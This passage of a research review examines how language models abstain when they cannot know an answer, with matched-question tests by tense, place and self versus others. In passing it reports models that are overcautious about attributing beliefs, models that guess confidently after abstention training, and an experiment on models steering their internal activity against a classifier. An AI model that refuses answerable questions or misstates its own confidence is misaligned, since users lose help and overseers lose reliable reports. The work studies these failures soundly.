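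Besides place, the local questions differed from the trivia in that they concerned recent news, came from different writers, and had human graders who could give partial credit. Kale accepts that locality alone may not explain the result, and recommends a benchmark whose questions differ only in locality.

Tests that compare places also need to control for language. Terranova and colleagues used the same 1,000 questions in seven languages, none requiring regional knowledge, and found that calibration was best in English whichever way they measured confidence. A test that asked about London in English and about Solapur in Marathi would mix the effect of language with any effect of place.

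Li and colleagues' study has the same problem, but it suggests that what models recall may vary by country. It asked four models to rank 30 shares and funds by expected return over a month, either before or after the point where each model's knowledge declined. Good results before that point may come partly from the models remembering what happened. Compared with an older model's rankings, the four models' rankings became clearly worse after that point for the American market (rank correlation fell by 0.33), but not for the Chinese market (0.05). The models may have remembered more about American prices, although the study also used English for one market and Chinese for the other.

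### Three meanings of "local"

People use "local" for things near them, things that few sources mention, and things that nobody has written down. These are easy to confuse, but they lead to different predictions about a model:

- **Near the user.** A Parisian who asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is wants a fact about their own city, but the whole world has written about it, so the model should answer.
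- **Thinly documented.** A small town's newspaper may have named the head of its council in 1985. The model may never have seen that newspaper, so it should often abstain, even if the user lives on the other side of the world. Kale's questions are local in this sense.
- **Recorded nowhere.** Only the people at a market stall know what the owner sold first this morning. No amount of training text would help, so the model should abstain wherever the stall is.

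A model without search tools learns about places from text rather than from being near them, so its expected order of abstention can be the reverse of the human one. Suppose a researcher asks similar factual questions about Paris and a small town, and an honest model abstains whenever it doesn't know the answer. It abstains on 10% of the questions about Paris and 70% of those about the town. If it followed the human order, it would abstain more on the place farther from the user, which is Paris for a user who lives in the town.

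| Where the user lives | Abstains on the near place | Abstains on the far place | Gap (far − near) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 10% | 70% | +60 points |
| The small town | 70% | 10% | −60 points |

The model gives the same replies in both rows, but it passes the test when the user is the Parisian and fails badly when the user is the resident of the town. If every place in a test appears as often on the near side as on the far side, the average gap will be zero for any model whose replies don't depend on where the user is. A positive gap from such a model would only show that the researcher had put more famous places on the near side.

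Questions about a distant time can be harder for models, just as questions about a small town are harder than questions about Paris. When Dhingra and colleagues trained models on news from a single year, the models did worse on both earlier and later years than on the training year, with a steeper decline for later years.

A researcher testing a model without search tools should therefore rank places by how much people have written about them, for example by counting how often each appears in a large collection of web pages. Questions whose answers nobody has recorded make a useful control, because the model should abstain on them equally often for Paris and for the town. If it answers more of them for Paris, it is treating the place's fame as evidence that it can answer correctly.

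## Experiments that separate future tense from unknowability

To detect a model that declines every question about the future, researchers need questions about the future that have a definite answer and questions about the present that nobody can answer. Benchmarks rarely include either kind. Aggarwal (2026) wrote both kinds for *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, which also tests models on unpredictable questions about markets, sport and weather.

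### Answering questions about future prices

In the main experiment, Aggarwal asked 12 models whether a share price would rise over a short period. Each model could answer, ask to use a search tool, or decline. A model that answered also gave the probability of a rise. The 40 cases came from after the models' training cutoffs, and the price rose in about half of them. Aggarwal treats declining as the right choice, because short-term price movements are close to random and a search can't find a future price.

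The models answered far more often when the prompt included market data.

| What the model saw | Answered |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market data | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different company | 3.5% |

The full panel didn't help the models predict. Their answers had a Brier score of 0.281, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. In 65% of cases where one price rose and another fell, the models gave the higher probability to the one that fell.

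Most of these answers were cautious. With the full panel, the stated probability was on average only 7.7 points from 50%, compared with 4.7 points for the question alone. The models had largely moved from abstaining to hedging, so the change is large when measured by abstentions alone but very small when measured by stated confidence.

The panel would also change the result of an order test. Suppose a researcher pairs these questions with questions about past prices, which the models always answer. If requests to search count as abstentions, the gap in abstention rates would be about 94 points without market data and 46 points with the full panel, even though the future prices are equally unpredictable in both cases. Gaps are therefore not comparable between tests that supply different background material.

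Models also abstain more when the prompt gives them the option. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 forecasting questions with four models that are now old. One prompt told the models not to give a forecast if they believed they couldn't. Under that prompt, they gave no forecast in about 160 of 400 attempts (38% of the study's 419 missing forecasts), compared with about 2% of attempts under the other 37 prompts. An experiment that doesn't mention declining may produce too few abstentions on either side to compare.

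### Real data and invented data

A second experiment tested whether the models responded to the information in the panel or just to the presence of a panel. Aggarwal used 24 new events and replaced every figure in the panel with one from another date, keeping only the name of the asset. The replacement figures were consistent with one another, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the change.

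The 12 models answered 36.8% of questions with invented data, 37.6% with real data and 24.5% with no panel. The invented panel therefore raised the share answered almost as much as the real one did. The no-panel condition still included a few figures, such as the recent price change, which are listed in an appendix.

More information can be a good reason to abstain less. In *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), models refused fewer forecasting questions when they received more recent and relevant information. Unlike prices from the wrong date, which could not have helped, this information might have improved their forecasts.

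The averages hide large differences between models. Three Claude models answered 1.4% of the questions without a panel and 40.3% with either the real or the invented one. They account for about 10 of the 13 points by which the average rose with real data. Four other models never answered, although one of them mostly produced output that the software couldn't read. Another three answered nearly every time. The result is therefore strong evidence about a few models but only weak evidence about language models in general.

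### Judging a question before answering it

Aggarwal also repeated the main experiment but told the models to first judge whether the outcome was knowable and then choose what to do. With the full panel, the models called the uncertainty irreducible 90% of the time, meaning that no available information could remove it. Including the cases without market data, they answered only 4 of the 910 questions they had described this way, or 0.4%.

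The instruction reduced the overall share of answers with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%, so the extra text alone does not explain the fall. Nearly all the remaining answers came from the roughly 10% of cases that the models had not classified as irreducible.

Aggarwal concludes that the models can already judge what is knowable but don't use that judgement when they choose whether to answer. Other studies have found similar mismatches. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) found that models often act against their stated confidence, and that stronger models are not reliably more consistent. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models show signs of recognising that a problem has no solution, but often don't abstain in their final answer. In *One Fabrication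 Is Enough* (2026), forecasting models usually mentioned that two news articles conflicted but still favoured one outcome.

Aggarwal's result has another explanation. The instruction may produce a judgement that the model would not otherwise have made, and once the model has written that an outcome is unknowable, answering would contradict its own text. In that case, the models that answered without the instruction failed to assess whether the outcome was knowable, rather than judging it unknowable and answering anyway.

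### Declining the right questions

Aggarwal added answerable controls in a further experiment on cryptocurrency prices, sport and weather, to detect models that decline everything. These questions came with the same panels but asked about something the panel showed, such as whether a price had already risen. Each of the 12 models answered at least 98.6% of the controls, almost always correctly, so they could read the panels.

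The discrimination score, which statisticians call Youden's J, compares the two kinds of question:

score = decline rate on unknowable questions − decline rate on answerable questions

Grok 4.3, for example, declined 63 of 72 unknowable questions and none of the 72 answerable ones, so it scored 87.5 − 0 = 87.5 points. If it had declined all 144 questions, it would have scored 100 − 100 = 0, the same as a model that declined none. This is the same subtraction as the gap in an order test, but here the researcher knows that the model should answer every question in the answerable group.

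The table shows how five of the models responded to the unknowable questions with the full panel. None of them declined an answerable question, so each model's score equals its decline rate.

| Model | Answered | Asked to search | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.1% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.8% | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
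| Grok 4.3 | 11.1% | 0% | 87.5% |

Haiku never answered an unknowable question, but it scored lower than Grok because its requests to search didn't count as declining. Haiku is the smallest of the three Claude models, so a model's general ability doesn't predict its score well. Most of these models now have newer versions.

Some of the questions were more knowable than others. The weather panel included a real forecast of the chance of rain, which has some predictive value ten days ahead. Aggarwal accepts that a model may have been right to answer close to that figure.

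### Why a rule about the future scores perfectly

In these sets, every unknowable question is about the future and every answerable one is about the present. A model that declined every question about the future would decline all the unknowable questions and none of the answerable ones. It would score 100 − 0 = 100, higher than any of the 12 models scored.

A model that declined every question about the future would withhold many useful forecasts, because many future events are at least partly predictable. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison is uncertain because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

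Other abstention tests have similar shortcuts. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained a simple program to recognise unanswerable questions in the SelfAware benchmark from the words they contained. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, it would identify the unanswerable one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 59% on questions posted on Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption. Using real questions from a single source therefore removes much of the shortcut. This wouldn't work for an order test on time, because questions about the past and future usually differ in tense, so the test needs answerable and unanswerable questions in both tenses.

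*Mood Matters* (2026) notes that safety refusals can also vary with tense. Researchers must therefore count them separately from refusals due to missing knowledge.

### Crossing tense with knowability

Aggarwal ran the control for tense on a small model, a version of Qwen2.5-3B (3 billion parameters) trained to decline unknowable questions. The training set contained 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, and none about shares, cryptocurrency or weather. Some unknowable cases came with a panel of irrelevant figures, and Aggarwal matched these with cases whose panel contained the answer.

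After training, the model answered none of the 40 original share-price questions, however much market data it was given. A model that had only learned to abstain on questions about the future would produce the same result, so the control uses 240 new questions that vary tense and knowability independently. Aggarwal gives the alarm and covered-die examples, and the other two are illustrations.

| | Present | Future |
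|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 72 questions: does a jar with five red and two blue marbles hold more red ones? | 48 questions: will an alarm set for 25 minutes from now ring before the hour? |
| Unknowable | 54 questions: did a die that someone has just rolled and covered show at least 6? | 66 questions: will the next toss of a fair coin land heads? |

The answerable questions about the future require only simple calculations with clocks, timers or calendars. A model that declined questions just because they were about the future would decline all of these and answer every question about a covered die. The trained model instead answered the calculation questions and declined the ones about the die.

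| | Rule about the future | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Declined answerable questions about the future | 100% | 0% |
| Declined unknowable questions about the present | 0% | 100% |
| Score on present questions only | 0 | 97 |
| Score on future questions only | 0 | 100 |
| Score on all 240 questions | 15 | 98 |

The last row shows why the two tenses need separate scores. The rule about the future declines 66 of the 120 unknowable questions (55%) and 48 of the 120 answerable ones (40%). It scores 15 points overall only because more of the unknowable questions are about the future. Within either tense, it declines answerable and unknowable questions at the same rate, so it scores zero.

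The trained model declined every unknowable question, whether the event had already happened out of sight or had not happened yet. A second training run gave the same scores. Many people in the betting experiments, by contrast, treated the two kinds of event differently.

The control doesn't exclude every shortcut. Many of its unknowable questions contain words such as "fair", "hidden" or "covered", and the model might have learned to decline questions with those words. Aggarwal points out that the model also declined the questions on cryptocurrency, sport and weather, which contain no such words. But a model could get all of those right by declining questions about the future. A model that declined any question with a randomness word and any forecast about prices, sport or weather would pass both tests. Unknowable questions about the present that contain no randomness words would be a better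 control.

Aggarwal classifies 15 of the 54 unknowable questions about the present as cases of true randomness and the other 39 as cases of missing information. The model declined all 15, but that is a small sample.

Answering is also sometimes better than declining when the event is random. If the covered die has six sides, "no" is the right answer to the example five times out of six. Under the scoring rule described earlier, with τ at 0.5, a model should answer "no" and say that it is about 83% sure. Questions about events with a 50% chance, such as a coin landing heads, avoid this problem.

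Aggarwal reports results on the control only for the trained model and its variants, so Grok 4.3's high score on the main sets could still partly reflect a rule of abstaining on any question about the future. The low scores of models such as GPT-5.4 are easier to interpret, because a model that answers every question about the future is not following that rule.

### When the trained model has no room to reason

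The training worked reliably only when the response format allowed reasoning. Aggarwal asked for reasoning in two formats, either one sentence or a longer passage, and the trained model wrote it in all 528 replies. In a third format, Aggarwal asked only for a decision and a probability, and the model wrote no reasoning in any of the 288 replies.

When allowed to reason, six training runs scored between 62 and 100 on each of the three subjects. Without reasoning, the main run scored 54 on cryptocurrency, 4 on sport and −8 on weather. Another run scored zero on all three, while a third still scored at least 83. Accuracy on the answerable questions also fell, from at least 89% to between 46% and 78% across all the versions tested. The formats were not always tested on the same questions, so the format may not explain the whole decline.

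The tense control allows a cleaner comparison because its questions stayed the same. Without room to reason, the model declined only 20% to 28% of the unknowable questions about the present. On future questions, its decline rate for unknowable questions minus its rate for answerable ones was between 62 and 79 points, so it must have declined at least 62% of the unknowable ones. That is at least 34 percentage points higher than its rate for unknowable questions about the present.

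Some of that difference may be reasonable. This format also offered a search tool, which could in principle reveal the result of a past roll but not a future one. Asking to search for the hidden result would count as a failure to decline. But a researcher who used only this format would find a large effect of tense that is almost absent in the others.

Some failures were worse than a wrong request to search. In one run of a variant trained on 516 cases, the model answered every unknowable question about cryptocurrency and weather when it could not reason before answering. Its stated probabilities were on average 18.5 percentage points from 50%, further than those of the 12 untrained models in the main experiment. A model can therefore be trained to abstain correctly in one format and still guess confidently in another.

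### Words for facts and forecasts

A model that registers the right amount of doubt still has to choose words that express it. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, used short stories to test how eight open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters choose such words. They inferred what the models had learned about the words from these choices and did not examine the models' internal states.

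In the first experiment's 150 stories, somebody hides a toy in one of three boxes. The toy "has to" be in the third box if the story rules out the other two, but "may" be in either remaining box if the story rules out only one. In some stories, someone moves the toy, and the question is where it would be if they hadn't.

The four larger models chose the right word in 80% to 95% of cases, and the smaller ones in 51% to 72%. Models generally did better when "has to" was correct, so they tended to express certainty where the evidence supported only a possibility.

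Scoring the stories in pairs gives a clearer result. Qwen2-7B was right 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance, but got both versions of a story right in only 2.4% of pairs. In nearly all the other pairs, it must have got exactly one version right by choosing the same word for both. Its hedges therefore contained almost no information about the evidence.

In the second experiment, models had to complete a sentence with "I know", "I believe" or "I doubt". In one story, Hunter moves a pear from a bottle to an envelope after Ella has left. The model should choose "I know" for the statement that the pear is in the envelope, "I believe" for the statement that Ella will look for it in the bottle, and "I doubt" for the statement that she will look in the envelope. The larger models were right in 61% to 73% of cases, and none got all eight statements about a story right more than 6% of the time.

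All the models did better on statements of fact than on statements about people's beliefs. They may find forecasts harder to describe, or other minds, but the design can't separate these explanations because every statement about a belief says where someone "will look", while every statement of fact is in the past or present tense, such as "the pear is in the envelope". The answer key also requires "believe" for a well-supported prediction, although some speakers would say they "know" that Hunter will look where he has just put the pear.

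Li and colleagues could separate the effect of future tense from the effect of describing someone's beliefs by adding statements such as "Ella thinks the pear is in the bottle" and "the pear will be in the envelope in a minute". Newer models probably choose hedging words better, since the larger models generally did. But a test that relies on hedging should still check that the model can use those words correctly when the story contains all the evidence.

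### The same design for other minds and distant places

A similar design could test the other two asymmetries by varying who or what place the question is about, instead of its tense. The table gives possible questions for each.

| The question concerns | Answerable | Not answerable |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Which language has the model used in this conversation? | How many people are using the model right now? |
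| Another person | Which language does Ana speak, if the text says she speaks only Polish? | Which number from 1 to 10 is Ana thinking of? |
| A place near the user | What is the temperature outside, according to a reading in the prompt? | Which card is face down on the user's table? |
| A distant place | What is the temperature in a village abroad, according to a reading in the prompt? | Which card is face down on a table in that village? |

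A model that declined every question about other people, or every question about distant places, would score zero in the corresponding row. A model that tracked the available information would score highly in all four rows. Somebody knows or could find out the answers to the questions in the last column, so researchers should report them separately from questions about events that haven't happened.

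When the prompt supplies the facts, questions about famous places are no easier than questions about obscure ones. But this tests only whether the model notices what a text leaves out. Şenol and colleagues found that models good at this were not necessarily good at recognising gaps in their training. A second set of questions should therefore rely on facts from the training data, and its answerable and unanswerable questions should be about equally well-documented people and places.

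Questions about other people also need a control for privacy. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four closely matched questions for a similar purpose. In each set, one question asks about something that doesn't exist or that the model can't know, another asks for something real but sensitive, such as private information, and the other two are harmless, answerable versions of these. If a model refused the sensitive question about a stranger but answered the harmless version, a researcher could attribute the refusal to privacy or safety rules rather than to how little the model knows about other people.

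## Experiments on knowledge of oneself and of others

"Self versus others" can mean three different comparisons for a language model, because it is less clear who the "self" is than it is with a person. Researchers have studied these comparisons separately.

| What is compared | Question about the self | Question about another |
|---|---|---|
| What the model knows and what another agent knows | Do you know what is in the box? | Does your teammate know what is in the box? |
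| What the user believes and what a third person believes | Do I believe that the Earth is flat? | Does Mary believe that the Earth is flat? |
| How the model behaves and how another model behaves | Which animal would you name? | Which animal would GPT-4o name? |

In the comparison of beliefs, the "self" is the user, so the results say nothing about how well a model knows itself.

### A game about who knows what

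Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, compares a model's grasp of its own knowledge with its grasp of a teammate's. The model plays a text game as player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. They start in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. Anyone in the room sees every object that goes into a container or moves between containers. Anyone outside learns only who enters and leaves. At the end of each scenario, the host announces which player will have to name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that player's team a point, but first the model can do one of three things:

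- ask another player what a container holds, which costs half a point;
- tell another player what a container holds, which also costs half a point;
- pass, which is free.

In one scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves the room. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. The host announces that B will have to say what is in the bag. The model has seen everything, but B still believes the bag holds the apple. The model should tell B about the ball, because telling B loses half a point and a right answer from B earns a full point. If B had stayed in the room, B would already know, and the model should pass.

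In other scenarios, the host will question the model itself. For example, C puts an apple in the box, and the model leaves while the others stay. Any of them could have moved the apple since, so the model should ask B. GPT-5 passed instead of asking when it had to reply with only an action. When it could reason in writing first, it noted that the others might have moved things and asked B.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people recruited from online groups about AI alignment. The people did about equally well whether they had to judge their own knowledge or their teammate's. Ackerman uses this small, unusual human sample only to confirm that the scenarios are clear.

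Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance at any of the tasks. Some recent models matched the human group at judging whether the teammate knew the answer, but none was clearly better than chance at judging whether it knew the answer itself. Ackerman then ran two more tests on the more capable models, again without written reasoning. In one, the models were asked whether they, or B, knew for certain what a container held, and answered "yes" or "no". In the other, they read a list of what each player knew or had last seen, instead of the story, and then chose an action.

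| Task (chance is 50%) | About itself | About its teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action after the story | 53.2% | 89.3% |
| Answering "yes" or "no" after the story | 61.5% | 95.0% |
| Choosing an action after the list | 91.9% | 98.1% |

Five of the seven models that chose actions after the story scored exactly 50% on themselves, the score a model would get by passing every time. The yes-or-no scores varied more, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 52.5% on itself and Gemini 3 Flash 77.5%. Seven of the weakest models averaged 73.8% on themselves and 86.4% on the teammate, so the weaker group reported its own ignorance better than the stronger group did.

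The scoring system doesn't seem to explain why the models passed. If q is the chance that the object is still where the model last saw it, passing earns q points on average, while asking earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if B answers truthfully. Asking is better only if q is below 0.5, so a model could reasonably pass while recognising that it isn't certain. But the models also did badly on the yes-or-no question, which has no points attached. With the list, where the penalties were the same as in the original game, six of the seven models made the right choice about themselves every time.

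The gap between 61.5% and 95.0% may partly reflect a difference in what the stories state. The story describes the switch that B missed, but it can't describe what happened after the model left, so the model has to consider events that the text doesn't mention. A fairer test would have the model and B leave together while C and D stay, and then ask what either the model or B knows. People coped with both kinds of scenario, though Ackerman cites research suggesting that children recognise this kind of ignorance in themselves only after the age of five.

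Written reasoning brought the best models close to a perfect score on every task, but it didn't work reliably for all models. DeepSeek-R1 asked B in a scenario where it had left a stapler in a box, but passed in an almost identical one with a brick in a basket. Models that referred to themselves as "you" in their reasoning tended to do worse than those that wrote "I". However, very frequent use of "I" was associated with repeated claims in the reasoning that the model knew the answer.

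### The user's beliefs and Mary's

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether models can separate what someone believes from what is true. In one task from their benchmark, KaBLE, a user states a belief, such as that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks, "Do I believe that?" Other questions attribute the belief to a third person. The right answer is "yes" either way, because the question is about what the person believes. The models confirmed 54.4% of false beliefs when the user held them and about 80.7% when a third person did.

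A journal version covering 24 models followed in November 2025. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that models released from May 2024 onwards answered 95% of questions about other people's false beliefs correctly, but only 62.6% of those about the user's own. GPT-4o confirmed that the user held a belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. For DeepSeek R1, the figures were more than 90% and 14.4%. These models are old now, so the size of the gap in current models is uncertain.

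The evidence in the questions supports the opposite, since a user who says "I believe this" is a better source on their own belief than on Mary's. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the models tended to correct the user's facts instead of acknowledging the belief. That tendency may come from training, since a user with a false belief often needs a correction, whereas Mary isn't in the conversation to receive one. Adding "really" to the question ("Do I *really* believe that?") also lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%, although the word may invite some doubt.

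KaBLE also offers the reply "undeterminable", which is the closest it comes to abstention. Accuracy scores count both that reply and "no" as wrong, so they don't show how often models chose it. In the journal version, the newer models answered wrongly on roughly 37% of questions about the user's false beliefs and 5% of those about the third person's. If every error about the user was "undeterminable" and every error about the third person was "no", the models abstained 37 percentage points more often about the user. If it was the other way round, they abstained 5 points more often about the third person. The tendency to correct users suggests that many of the errors were denials, so the difference in abstention could be small.

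### Can a model know itself better than another model can?

Most philosophers think people have privileged access to their own minds, meaning that they know them in a way nobody else can. If models have something similar, they have a reason to be more confident about themselves than about other models. Otherwise, an honest model with the same information about itself and another model should abstain about equally often on questions about either.

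*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for privileged access by asking models to predict their own replies. In a typical question, a model was given a prompt, such as the unfinished phrase "Near the summits of Mount", and had to predict the second letter of the reply it would write, without writing out any reasoning. If the model would write "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". Researchers could check the prediction by giving the model the same prompt on its own.

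The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on new kinds of prompt.

| Model whose replies they predicted | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% right | 31.8% right (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% right | 36.6% right (Llama 3.1 70B) |

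Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in capability alone can't explain the result. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

Before this training, however, the models predicted their own replies little better than if they had always guessed the most common one. The trained models also failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether a user's hint or challenge would sway Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o 76.5%.

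In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the other is a different kind of model. They therefore compared closely related models, including versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

They tested 21 open models without any extra training. Their grammar test used pairs of sentences such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model's preference between two sentences is

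preference = ln P(first sentence) − ln P(second sentence)

where P is the probability the model gives to writing that sentence. If it gives the first sentence 20 times the probability of the second, the preference is ln 20, or about 3. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English. If it had privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should have followed them more closely than they followed a near-twin's.

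Models predicted the preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they had no further advantage in predicting their own. On grammar, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The models mostly chose the right sentence whether judged by their answers or by their probabilities, so they had understood the question. A second test, on which of two words should come next in a text, gave the same result.

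Another experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers the objection about similarity. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. On prompts where its replies had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, even though the two versions were closely related. But the extra training could have changed the predictions directly, along with the behaviour. A stronger test would repeat the original experiment with two nearly identical models, training both to predict the same one of the two.

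The two studies can both be right. Models may have some access to their own short replies but make little use of it when they answer questions about themselves, unless they are trained to. For an order test, models without this training matter more, because they are the ones most people use. *Strangers to Themselves* also found no advantage when models predicted their own behaviour.

A correct report about oneself doesn't prove privileged access. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept. That person can say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the reading. The researchers asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, was high or low. Whatever the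 setting, the models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's.

### Knowing when one will be right

For abstention, the most useful self-knowledge would be whether the model's answer will be right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity contains private information about this. They recorded the activity of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as each processed a question, before it answered. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a given model would answer correctly, using either its own activity or another model's.

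On the full sets of questions, a model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected this was because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. If two models both find a question hard, signs of difficulty in one also predict failure in the other.

The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Among these, a model's own activity was slightly more informative than another's on factual questions, by about 5%, but not on maths questions. The researchers suggest that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised, whereas any capable model can detect how hard a maths problem is.

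Even on factual questions, then, most of the information about whether a model will be right seems to be available from outside the model. A model could abstain sensibly, and pass many order tests, by judging how obscure a question looks, without detecting anything private about its own memory. The small private advantage would matter on questions that look equally obscure, where only the model's own memory distinguishes what it has learned from what it hasn't.

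Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, tested whether models can control their internal activity, which is a different skill from reporting it. They told four models to repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise the score given to each repetition. A classifier computed the score from the model's internal activity, for example by detecting positive or negative sentiment, but the models weren't told this. Since the text never changed, a model could raise its score only by changing its activity.

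Half of the comparison rewarded activity in one direction and half in the opposite direction. The expected difference between the halves was statistically significant in 45 of 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure, but it was always small and didn't appear consistently across models. In the sentiment test, the readings drifted upwards even when the scores were random. These results are weak evidence that the models can control their internal activity, though failure at such an indirect task doesn't show that they can't. The results also leave open whether the models can report that activity accurately.

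### Tracking other minds is not abstaining about them

In Ackerman's results, models judge others' knowledge better than their own, but it doesn't necessarily follow that they should abstain less about others than about themselves. "B doesn't know what is in the bag" is a definite answer about B, so a model that gives it correctly has recognized B's ignorance without abstaining.

The yes-or-no test shows how far accuracy and abstention can diverge. A model with the average scores would get 95 of 100 questions right about its teammate and about 62 of 100 right about itself. The test gave models no option to decline, so the gap in an order test would be zero. If a model could decline and recognised its own weakness, it should abstain more on questions about itself, the reverse of the human order. If it didn't recognise that weakness, it would keep answering.

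A model can also track what other people know and believe well and still be too cautious about them. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a 2026 rerun of FANToM, a benchmark of conversations in which people leave, miss something and return. Models must work out what each person believes and who knows what. The strictest score credits a conversation only if the model answers every such question about it correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023, and GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people.

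Some of the remaining errors came from excessive caution. In one conversation, Tatianna described using her difficulties to help others, and another participant praised her for turning a challenge into an opportunity. Cash, a third participant, heard this, but GPT-5.5 would not attribute the relevant belief to him without an explicit statement. More generally, models tended to leave people off lists of those who knew something. In an order test, this tendency could make models abstain more about others, as people do, even where the conversation contained enough evidence to answer.

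### The missing experiment

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have compared how often models abstain on matched questions about themselves and about others. Ackerman reports knowing of no other research that directly examines the gap between a model's perspective on itself and on others. The game in Ackerman's study measures correct choices, not abstention on questions about minds.

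Binder and colleagues' prediction task could supply the comparison if models were allowed to say "I don't know". Researchers would ask two models, A and B, to each predict both models' replies to the same prompts. They would show each model an equal number of earlier replies by A and by B, so that neither had more public information about itself than about the other. They would then run the prompts to check the predictions.

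Using both models matters because one may be harder to predict than the other. The average gap is

gap = ½ × [(A's abstention about B − A's about A) + (B's abstention about A − B's about B)]

The table gives two invented results.

| | A about A | A about B | B about A | B about B | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model abstains more about the other | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% | +10 points |
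| Both models find B harder to predict | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 points |

A researcher who tested only model A would find a positive gap in both cases. In the second case, A's gap of 20 points exists only because B is less predictable, and B's gap of −20 points cancels it out.

A positive average gap would match the human order, but it would show unfounded confidence if the models predicted themselves no more accurately than they predicted others. The researchers could check their accuracy by making the models guess in a separate run, including on the questions they had declined.

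### Training in self-description

Developers influence how models describe themselves, and this alone could make a model abstain more about others than about itself, or the reverse. Suppose a researcher asks two models whether they are in pain and whether a stranger is, and both abstain on 90% of the questions about strangers. One model has learned to reply that it is a program and feels nothing, so it never abstains about itself and has a gap of +90 points. The other has learned to reply that it can't know whether it feels anything, so it always abstains about itself and has a gap of −10 points. Both models could still have the same information about themselves. Binder and colleagues note that researchers currently presume a model's answers to questions about its own suffering or desires are artefacts of its training data.

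Questions about the second letter of a reply are less likely to trigger a rehearsed answer, but a model may still have learned a general habit of disclaiming knowledge of itself. Researchers could test for this by showing a model a set of its own earlier replies, describing them as "yours" in one prompt and as another model's in a second, and asking for the same prediction in both. If the model abstained more under one label, the difference would come from how it had learned to talk about itself or about others, since the replies were identical. Binder and colleagues' training data already contained a similar mismatch, because it addressed the outsider as "you" while showing it the other model's behaviour.

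## What makes a model abstain

A model may abstain because it is uncertain, because of how a question is worded, or because of a habit it learned in training. An order test can check honesty only if uncertainty is the cause. To identify the cause, researchers have altered models' internal signals, instructions or training and measured how their abstentions changed.

### Raising and lowering confidence

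Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They used 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and one correct answer. In the first phase, models had to choose one option. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its choice and rescaled it to match how often the model was right on a separate set of questions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 63.7% right.

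In the second phase, the models could also decline. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence in the first phase helped to predict which ones. With confidence in percent, its behaviour roughly followed the curve

chance of abstaining = 1 / (1 + e^((confidence − 77) / 20))

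The model was therefore equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence. It abstained about 73% of the time at 57% confidence and 27% at 97% confidence.

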